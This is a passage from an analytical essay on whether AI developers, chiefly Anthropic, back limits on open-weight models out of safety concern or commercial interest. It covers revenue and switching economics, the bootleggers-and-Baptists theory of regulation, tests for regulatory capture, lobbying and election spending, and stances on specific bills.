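There are good reasons to think the share is small. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within six to twelve months but the cost of switching does not. Customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their systems for testing and releasing software, and swapping the model would not undo that integration. Interconnects likewise describes closed developers as earning their money from the most demanding knowledge work, while the market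 for open models grows more slowly. A customer who always wants the best model has little reason to leave when an open-weight model matches the previous best.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest that it has lost little revenue so far as open-weight models catch up. Rijo gives its net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Open-weight models matched several older Claude models during that year. Those customers might have spent more without the competition, but any loss was small compared with the growth.

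Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that some companies were reconsidering their spending on AI and looking into cheaper models. Usage charges made up about 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese article on the share prospectus. Customers who pay by usage can often cut spending without waiting for a subscription to end.

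The right margin is also hard to choose. Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the second quarter and negative in the third, but operating margin is too low for this purpose because it counts costs, such as researchers' pay, that would remain if a tenth of the customers left. 虎嗅网 reports that computing and infrastructure took 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which would imply a margin of about 50% if all of that cost fell in proportion to lost revenue. Some of it must have gone on training, since the same ratio was over 1,000% in 2023, when the company had few customers. So 50% looks somewhat low, and Wing's estimate of more than 80% for access sold to programmers is a reasonable upper figure.

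Long contracts for computing could push the margin higher still. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *亏了800亿的Anthropic冲刺IPO，其最大对手却想学DeepSeek了* (2026), Anthropic had committed to buying at least $518 billion of computing over ten years, and about four-fifths of that either cannot be cancelled or must be paid for even if Anthropic does not use it. Under such contracts, the company saves very little when a customer leaves. In the third quarter, however, Anthropic was short of computers, and Rijo reports that it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at well above its usual cost. If some customers had left then, Anthropic could have rented less of the most expensive capacity and might have lost little profit on them.

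The formula also leaves out customers who stay but get a lower price. If Anthropic had to cut prices by 5% for the remaining 90% of its business, it would lose about $255 million a month. That is nearly as much as it would lose from customers leaving, because a price cut reduces revenue without reducing costs. A cheap open-weight rival can therefore hurt a closed developer even if few customers switch.

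### Compliance costs

A safety rule can also help large companies without changing the lag, through the compliance costs that worried Masnick. Suppose testing, outside audits and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year, a made-up figure, regardless of size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about $68 billion, so the rule would cost it about 0.03% of revenue. A hypothetical developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 4%, and one with $50 million would pay 40%. If small developers had a 20% profit margin before the rule, those with less than $100 million in revenue would lose money under it.

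Waiting for approval has much the same effect. A startup that spends $10 million a month on staff and rented computers would spend $30 million during a three-month review, with nothing new to sell. A company that publishes its weights may find it harder to earn back either cost, because other companies can host the model and take the revenue.

This is a weaker barrier at the frontier than it seems. Anyone who trains a model good enough to compete with Anthropic's best already spends far more than $20 million on computing, so the rule would rarely stop them from trying. It would do more damage to companies that adapt and publish existing open-weight models, if the law treated them as developers, though an exemption for small developers could spare most of them. These companies also pose little threat to Anthropic. A hundred of them with revenue of $50 million each would together earn about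 7% of what Anthropic does. A leading firm would gain most from a rule that could stop a well-funded newcomer. Such a rule would have to cost the newcomer hundreds of millions of dollars or impose a long delay.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A company selling shares must disclose in its prospectus what might reduce its profits, so the prospectus is a useful check on what the company tells everyone else. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

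One of those risks is that other companies may distil or otherwise copy Anthropic's models. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a passage in which Anthropic warns that this could make its products less distinctive, let competitors sell at lower cost and reproduce its models' abilities without their safety controls. Anthropic therefore tells investors that the same act could harm both its business and the public.

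In the filing, Anthropic warns that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and sell their products faster. This counts somewhat against the idea that it sees regulation mainly as protection. But nobody would expect a list of risks to include a rule that the company would profit from. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the warning shows little about how seriously Anthropic takes this one.

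The same caution applies to the warnings about AI itself. Nolan quotes Anthropic as telling investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A careful lawyer would write this for a company whose chief executive often says so in public, though a critic might call it more advertising. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz also read it as meaning that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

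According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but the legal structure doesn't show how often they would.

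### What weakens the incentive

A closed developer profits from a longer lag only if the rule that creates it brings in more money than it costs. Many safety rules would also hold back the closed developers' own products. If a mandatory test delays every open and closed release by one month, the lag does not change. A closed developer gains from the test only if it delays open-weight models longer than closed ones, as a strict pass mark could.

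The cost of the delay can easily exceed the gain. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 14% a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, holding them back for a month would cost almost $390 million in profit at a 50% margin, more than the $280 million that an extra month of lag is worth in the example. If only half of the growth depended on new models, the cost would be a little under $200 million, and the company would gain overall. It would gain more if its closed rivals also had to wait, because customers couldn't switch to a better model in the meantime.

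Officials worried about dangerous models may also impose more restrictions than a company wants. Zhou recounts that Anthropic suspended all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the June export restrictions, and restored it once the Commerce Department relented. In the worked example, three days without any revenue would cost as much as an extra month of lag would bring in. The real suspension covered only two models, so each day cost less than in the example, but Anthropic warns investors that similar restrictions could return and last longer. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this kind of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research.

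Foreign competitors reduce the gain further, because an American law against publishing weights would not bind them. If half of the customers who would have left Anthropic for an American open-weight model were willing to use a Chinese one instead, the value of the month would fall from about $280 million to $140 million. If the law also delayed American closed models, the lag would shrink, because Chinese developers could keep publishing while the Americans waited. Some of the delay might pass to Chinese developers that distil American models, since they cannot copy a model before it is available. A closed developer interested only in profit would therefore gain more from limits on the use of Chinese models than from limits on what Americans may publish.

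Finally, the closed developers compete with one another. A customer who would have left Anthropic for an open-weight model might leave for OpenAI or Google instead, in which case Anthropic gains nothing from the longer lag. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, and Axios had warned in June that its lead could be fleeting. Price competition can also reduce the gain from a longer lag, because if closed developers push each other's prices down towards cost, an open-weight model has less profit to take away. On the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range model that it promoted partly on its low price. But if the gaps that AISI found are typical, closed developers' prices are not yet close to cost.

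### Why the incentive does not settle the motive

These forces could make the gain from a particular rule small or even negative. But if a longer lag places no burden on closed developers, they profit from it, and according to the time-window argument, defenders benefit too. A company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about money would both ask for such a lag, so one cannot infer a company's motive from the request.

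A company that cared about money would often keep its models closed, too. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs at the time, so a developer needs a longer-term reason to open its model.

The two imaginary companies would differ more over how long the delay should last and what it should cover. Extra time helps defenders less once they have installed the fixes they are going to install, but the profit continues as long as customers have no equal alternative. The company that cared about safety would therefore eventually stop asking for more time. It would also accept a delay that covered only dangerous abilities such as hacking, whereas the company that cared about money would want the delay to cover ordinary programming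 and office work, which most of its customers pay for.

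## Coalitions of the principled and the self-interested

In politics, one group often supports a rule out of concern for safety while another supports it for profit. Economists call such an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", and since 2023 opponents of AI regulation have used the phrase to explain why some AI companies ask to be regulated.

### Why an industry might want rules

The idea builds on a theory of the economist George Stigler (1971), who treated regulation as something that industries demand and governments supply. A state can help or hurt almost any industry because it can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise. Stigler's central thesis, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it.

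An industry can win favorable rules because a few companies gain a lot while many people each lose a little. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses a dollar, which is too little to justify writing to a legislator, while each company gains $20 million, which is enough to pay for a staff of lobbyists.

A retrospective in ProMarket points out that Stigler's sentence is too sweeping. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, argued that officials have to balance competing demands, so they give no single group everything it wants and serve at least part of the public interest.

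### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) grew out of his time in government. In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. Companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared that Yandle would get rid of them.

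Yandle's explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The two groups don't have to cooperate.

The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply money by putting some of their expected profits into politics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, a sequel published sixteen years later, Yandle argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own. Regulators go along because a simple, uniform rule is easy to enforce and leaves them fewer chances to make a mistake. Once the law is in force, the Baptists watch for violations, which protects the bootleggers' market for free.

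The bootleggers care most about the details. A ban on Sunday drinking might please the Baptists as much as a ban on Sunday sales, but the bootleggers would lose their customers. Yandle's oldest example of a profitable detail is the clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the dimensions London's weavers already used.

A modern example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning their exhaust, even if they burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased the producers of dirty eastern coal, because power companies now had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the west. In the 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000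 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose so much that its profit for one quarter was 81% higher than a year earlier.

Yandle lists some signs of such a coalition. The rule may prescribe a technology instead of a result, treat newcomers more strictly than existing companies, or exempt whatever is already in place. For AI, a limit on how much a model can help an attacker would prescribe a result. A requirement that every developer monitor its users would prescribe a technology. Closed developers already have that technology, but makers of open-weight models cannot provide it for downloaded copies.

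### Andreessen's version

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open source. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. As evidence, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail." The same banks then grew much larger.

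The following month, Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". His firm declined to say which companies he meant, according to Confino's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* (2023).

In the banking example, the banks grew after the law passed, but this does not show that the law caused their growth. They might have grown even more without it. Andreessen also replaces Yandle's example of Sunday closing laws with Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which most readers already regard as a failure.

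Andreessen also stretches the definition of a bootlegger. He writes that anyone who is paid a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". But Yandle's bootleggers profit from the restriction itself, whereas a university researcher usually earns the same salary whether or not a law passes. In notes on a copy of the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objects that one of Andreessen's examples of people "paid to attack AI" is a Stanford project that found many benefits in AI as well as some dangers.

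Jacobs adds that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he gets richer if AI succeeds. TIME cites figures showing that Andreessen's fund invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten others in 2023. He also sat on the board of Meta, which was then giving away its models.

Andreessen claims less for the bootleggers-and-Baptists model than many who repeat it. He says the bootleggers can exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", and that questioning people's motives is no substitute for answering their arguments. *The Precautionary Empire*, a later essay from his firm, a16z, makes a similar charge against advocacy groups, saying that some of their funders want to slow down competitors.

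### The parts on each side

Among supporters of restriction, the Baptists are people who want to delay open weights and have no model to sell. Toner is one of the milder examples, since she favours short delays but not a permanent ban. Closed developers are in the position of the bootleggers, at least when a rule delays their rivals more than it delays them.

Unlike Yandle's bootleggers, who stay out of sight and let others make the moral case, Anthropic makes it loudly and often. Yandle saw something similar after the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, when bootleggers began to appear "in Baptist costumes". American corn growers, for example, defended a subsidy for ethanol by presenting the fuel as a remedy for global warming. The costume metaphor implies that the speaker doesn't believe the moral argument. A company that believes its own warnings and profits from them is both a Baptist and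 a bootlegger.

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later working paper with almost the same title as Yandle's, says the most effective moral argument depends on who is in power. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington talked mainly about Chinese competition and theft. A company that wanted limits on open-weight models therefore had reason to emphasise China, but so did anyone sincerely worried about China.

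Openness also has principled supporters, or "Baptists", such as Howard, who fears a concentration of power, and the non-profit EleutherAI. Its self-interested supporters, or "bootleggers", include Nvidia, Microsoft and the investors in startups that build on free models. Truth on the Market describes the familiar strategy of "commoditizing a complement", or making one product (here, AI models) cheap so that people buy more of another that goes with it (chips and cloud computing). *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can also use open releases to influence what regulators pay attention to.

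Yandle's advice to look at the details also applies to the case for open models. The open letter hosted by Nvidia asks for more computing power for startups and researchers. Researchers do need it, but if the government paid for it, much of the money would probably go to Nvidia and to cloud companies such as Microsoft. Andreessen wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", partly so that students everywhere can learn to use AI. Students could learn nearly as much from a six-month-old model, so their needs do not justify ruling out a short delay for the most dangerous models. Companies that build products on the newest open-weight models would lose more from a delay than students would.

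### What the coalition does not show

Finding bootleggers behind a rule does not show that the rule is bad. Yandle notes that drug companies with approved products benefit when consumer groups defend a cautious approval process, because new competitors have to wait. Few people would conclude from this that the government should let companies sell untested drugs. The evidence that the scrubber rule was wasteful is that some plants could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning cleaner coal, not that some of the rule's supporters profited from it.

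Yandle thinks lasting social regulation needs both groups. If he is right, the presence of a coalition is especially weak evidence of whether a rule is good or bad. Suppose such coalitions back 90% of good rules and 95% of bad ones, and a given rule is equally likely to be good or bad. Finding a coalition behind the rule would then raise the chance that it is bad from 50% to only about 51%. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever good and bad rules attract bootleggers at nearly the same rate.

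The details of the rule are better evidence. If a clause in a safety law greatly increases one company's profits without improving safety, there is reason to suspect that clause, even if the rest of the law is sound.

### Whether AI rules are easy to capture

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, which Metcalf defines as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf does not oppose safety rules as such and notes that researchers, politicians and the public support them. The paper argues for caution, describes the injustices that captured rules could cause, and criticises some proposed remedies.

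Metcalf attributes the danger to rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and regulators knowing much less than those companies do. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that officials who don't understand a technology ask the people who do, and that those people tend to recommend the practices their own companies already follow. A competitor that works differently then has to change or leave the market.

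Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators rushed it through to prevent a privacy ballot initiative funded by a property developer, using some wording from lobbyists. Industry groups tried to shape the bill rather than defeat it, and large companies could absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson concludes that the alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be". But he also says that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith.

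In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written before he worked for OpenAI, Dean Ball argues against the suspicion that technology companies seek regulation to protect their market position. He accepts that regulated companies often shape rules to suit themselves, usually without corruption. But he writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and have more often exploited existing rules. He worries more that lawyers, doctors and media companies could press a central AI regulator to protect them from AI.

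The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* also differed from Andreessen. They mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Weak or absent rules would suit many sellers of open-weight models as well as closed developers, so the study gives little support to the idea that capture mostly means a ban on open models.

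### A stricter test for capture

People often allege capture without showing that an industry changed a policy for the worse. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2013), set a higher standard. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, implies that someone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Define the public interest, so that there is something to compare the policy with.
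2. Show that the policy repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favour.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

Capture also ranges from weak to strong, Carpenter writes in ProMarket. He suggests that one way to define the public interest is to look at the laws Congress has passed. Moss and Carpenter say the older belief that powerful companies inevitably buy their regulators no longer has compelling evidence behind it.

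Metcalf's definition needs a similar standard. To call a company's gain unjust, one has to say what a just rule would have been. Otherwise any safety rule that happened to help a large company would count as capture.

The first step of the test is hard to apply to open weights because Carpenter's benchmark is missing: Congress has not passed a law on how to weigh the benefits of open models against their risks. Each side would define the public interest to justify its own policy. A critic could instead use a standard that both sides might accept, such as that a rule should delay a release only if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefits it postpones.

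Critics have no American ban to examine at the second step, because Washington declined to impose one in 2026. A failed attempt to get a favourable rule may reveal a company's motives, but it isn't capture. One could equally ask whether supporters of open models captured the decision not to restrict them. Showing this would require evidence that restrictions would have served the public better and that the companies behind the open letter caused the retreat. White House officials had their own reason to retreat if, as one observer thought, they feared a closed AI oligopoly.

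Lobbying records matter at the third step. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted corporate influence into 27 patterns and found 249 cases in 100 news articles about the EU's AI law and three international summits. The tally is useful evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but it doesn't measure how far policy moved or whether the change left the public worse off.

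### What would separate the motives

A simple model shows which positions reveal something about a speaker's motives. Let *R* be the harm that a rule would prevent, *P* the change in the speaker's profit, and *w* the amount of profit the speaker would give up to prevent one unit of harm. Someone who weighs only these two things supports the rule if

*w × R + P > 0*

A company that cared only about money would have a *w* of zero. Every company supports a rule that both prevents harm and raises its own profit, so an observer learns nothing about *w* from that support. An observer can learn more from companies' positions on other rules.

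| Proposed rule | Cares only about safety | Cares only about profit | Cares about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces risk but lowers the speaker's profit | Supports it | Opposes it | Depends on the cost |
| Holds back rivals without reducing risk | Has no reason to support it | Supports it | Has some reason to support it |
| Restricts old models that no longer add risk | Lets it lapse | Keeps it while those models take customers | Has some reason to keep it |

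A company that supports a rule that would reduce its profits shows that it cares about something else too. For example, a month's delay to all its new models might cost Anthropic $390 million if all the company's growth depended on them. Supporting a law that required the delay would then suggest that Anthropic valued the law's benefits at more than $390 million. The cost could be much lower if the law also delayed OpenAI and Google. A company also risks little by supporting a law that has no chance of passing, so its willingness to accept such a delay without a law is better evidence.

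If a company supports a rule that only protects its profit, that shows it cares about money, but not that it is indifferent to safety. A company that cares about both might support that rule and also one that would cost it money. Amodei has disavowed a ban that would mainly protect American AI companies, which counts somewhat in his favour, although it is easy to disavow a ban that few people expect. OpenAI's record is less helpful to it. Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which the company urged the US government to ban models from DeepSeek, which it called "state-controlled". A ban might protect Americans who would otherwise send DeepSeek their data, but it would do little to stop foreign criminals from using weights that were already public.

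A company's stance on older open models can help show whether it objects for safety or commercial reasons, and this test gets easier to apply with time. Once anyone can download a model that is good at hacking, another model that is no better adds little hacking risk. A company worried only about hacking should then stop objecting to open models at that level, while a company worried about sales would object for as long as they took its customers. Whether a closed developer publishes its own old models is a less reliable test, because it may want to keep its training methods secret or may worry about dangers other than hacking.

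Supporters of openness face the same kind of test. Nvidia's commitment to open models would be more convincing if the company defended models designed to run on a competitor's chips, and Microsoft's would be more convincing if it published the models it could most profitably keep closed. A startup investor would show principle more clearly by supporting a cheap safety test that its own companies had to pass.

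A change of employer can also provide evidence, though it is often ambiguous. In 2025 Ball wrote that the benefits of open weights at the frontier probably outweighed their marginal risks for now, though this could change. By July 2026 he was working for OpenAI and complaining that open weights discourage investment. More capable models could explain why someone had become more worried about danger, but they don't so easily explain a complaint about investment. Ball may have thought the same about investment in 2025, however, and a person can support open models and still think they have an economic cost.

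## What lobbying records and political spending show

Federal law requires companies that lobby the US government to report every quarter how much they spent and which topics they raised, and campaign finance rules make many of their donations public. Neither record shows which side of an issue a company took. Evidence of that has to come from endorsements, comments to agencies and, in Anthropic's case, a leaked draft bill.

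### Lobbying by company and quarter

Anthropic and OpenAI did little lobbying until recently. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million. Both companies spent even more in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

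The table compares the two companies with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which favour open weights. Google is partly on both sides because it sells closed models, publishes open ones and signed July's open letter. Nvidia's second-quarter figure comes from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The first-quarter figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are estimates. Microsoft's is its half-year total of about $5 million, from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, minus its second-quarter spending. Nvidia's is a quarter of the $4.9 million that *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives for 2025, because Axios found that its spending had held steady.

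| Company | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Main topics reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |
| Nvidia | About $1.2 million | $1.25 million | Export controls |
| Microsoft | About $2.3 million | $2.69 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, patents, copyright |
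| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |

In the second quarter, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta together spent $9.93 million on lobbying, about three times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. But most of that money probably had nothing to do with open weights. Meta has been the biggest spender for years, largely because Congress keeps criticising how it treats children and their data. Its spending barely changed during the biggest fight over open weights so far, when Washington was arguing about Kimi K3. Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter, the third of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), compared with $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying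 heats up*, 2025).

For the same quarter, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* counts about $7.5 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. This total includes spending from both sides, since Nvidia led the campaign for open weights. Other counts also show a rise, but with lower totals. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.42 million. For the third quarter, the headline of 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) gives a total of almost $6 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report, which companies also include in their own reports, though this is a guess.

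Broader totals are even less useful for comparing the sides. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026. Neither total separates spending for open weights from spending against them, or from spending on data centre and tax policy.

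### What the topics leave out

Open-weight models are not among the topics Axios highlighted from these reports. That doesn't rule out lobbying about them, because the topics are broad. For example, the private lobbying against Chinese open models that the New York Times described in July could fit under export controls, cybersecurity or safety standards.

Two companies can also report lobbying on the same topic but want opposite things. Anthropic and Nvidia both list export controls, but Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Anthropic had another reason to raise the subject in the second quarter, because the Commerce Department had just used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

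The list of offices that a company contacted is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury that quarter. They needed to see the Commerce Department to get the company's models back on sale, but a critic might suspect that they also proposed restricting Chinese AI labs, which the department had considered and the Treasury Secretary talked about in July. Much of Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying concerned a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. That dispute and the halt in sales could account for a good part of the increase in its lobbying spending.

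### Election money

The sums spent on elections are much larger than those spent on lobbying. Anthropic gave $40 million in two payments to Public First Action, a super PAC (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The $40 million is over ten times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

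The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, whose early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, groups tied to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator, while Leading the Future and others attacked him, and Bores lost.

Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers, including Anthropic, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law does not forbid anyone to publish weights. So Anthropic was supporting a politician whose best-known bill added to its own obligations. This is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants only rules that hurt others, although publishing a safety plan is a very small burden for a company that already has one.

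The contest also shows why election spending reveals little about the dispute over open weights. The donors disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI in general, and Brockman sided with Andreessen Horowitz, one of the most vocal advocates of open models, against Anthropic, which develops closed models as OpenAI does. A combined total therefore mixes donors who disagree about open weights with donors who disagree about regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and others. If that includes both of Anthropic's payments, the remaining donors gave roughly $140 million, three and a half times as much as Anthropic. Fortune (2026) had already reported almost $200 million in April, so the two totals probably cover different donors.

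Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, overstated the imbalance in donations when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Most of it was, but at least $40 million was on the other side.

James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat quoted by Earle, drew the opposite conclusion about Anthropic: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Either profit or concern about safety could explain a gift of this size. In the earlier worked example, one extra month of lag was worth about $280 million to Anthropic. At that rate, a company that cared only about profit would find $40 million a good investment if it raised the chance of six extra months of lag by about two and a half percentage points. But a company that feared a catastrophe might think $40 million a modest price for slightly better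 laws.

### Positions on particular rules

In February 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public how the government should treat models with widely available weights. OpenAI defended running its strongest models only on systems it controlled, saying this had let it shut out hackers linked to foreign governments, who could have used downloaded weights unnoticed. A rule based on this argument for closed frontier models would have burdened Meta more than anyone, but OpenAI did not ask for a ban. Meta argued for openness in its own response. That July the agency recommended monitoring the risks and leaving open weights unrestricted for the time being.

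California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, came closer to restricting releases. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and an outside audit for these models, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The bill did not ban open weights, and its shutdown requirement, in the final version, applied only to copies the developer controlled. But developers would have kept some responsibility for copies that other people modified cheaply, which is a bigger problem for a company that lets anyone download its model.

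If closed developers had mainly wanted to burden Meta, supporting SB 1047 would have been a good way to do it, but OpenAI opposed the bill, as Meta did. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024, and after legislators adopted many of them, it wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. Anthropic later endorsed a successor, SB 53, which mainly makes large developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) calls SB 53 "far weaker" and says Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, which overstates its objections.

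OpenAI may have opposed the bill because its lawyers expected the burden on the company to outweigh any advantage over Meta, so its opposition does not show that it was indifferent to competition from open models. Anthropic's position is also ambiguous. Its amendments made the bill easier to comply with and weakened the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, which helped Anthropic and every other company the bill covered, including those that publish weights.

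By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were backing rival bills in Massachusetts. The bill Anthropic endorsed would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and would have let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements, Axios reported. As described, neither bill would have stopped anyone from publishing model weights. Both companies would have had to comply with whichever bill passed, and complying with the one Anthropic endorsed would have cost more.

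Repeated testing could still burden open models more than closed ones. If a test six months after release found a new danger, a company that had published its weights might face a lawsuit over a model it no longer controlled. That would depend on how the law defined compliance. Requiring companies to fix whatever a test finds would discourage them from publishing weights at all, while requiring them only to test and report would be neutral between open and closed models.

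### Anthropic's leaked bill

A private proposal is more useful evidence than a public endorsement because the company has less reason to tailor it to an audience. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators who tested models would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) described Anthropic, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", as on the defensive.

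The leaked draft counts against the fear that Anthropic's call for mandatory testing would lead to a de facto ban on open weights. Few open-weight models, if any, would have met the draft's standard for being blocked, because they are months behind the best closed models. The government would also have had to go to court to block each model, which would have been a slow way to protect any company's market share. The main burden would have fallen on developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic.

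The draft could still have served Anthropic's interests. Overriding state laws would have spared it from following different rules in different states, though developers of open-weight models would have benefited too. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Allowing unlicensed evaluators would have made tests cheaper and perhaps easier to pass. But the backlash came from people who thought Anthropic was asking for too little regulation, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it wanted heavy rules to hurt smaller rivals.

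The draft is limited evidence of what Anthropic really wanted. Anthropic was trying to persuade a Congress that had shown little interest in strict rules, so it may have asked for what it thought could pass. It also shared the draft with offices that might leak it, as one evidently did. A memo never meant for politicians would be better evidence.

### Requests for antitrust exemptions

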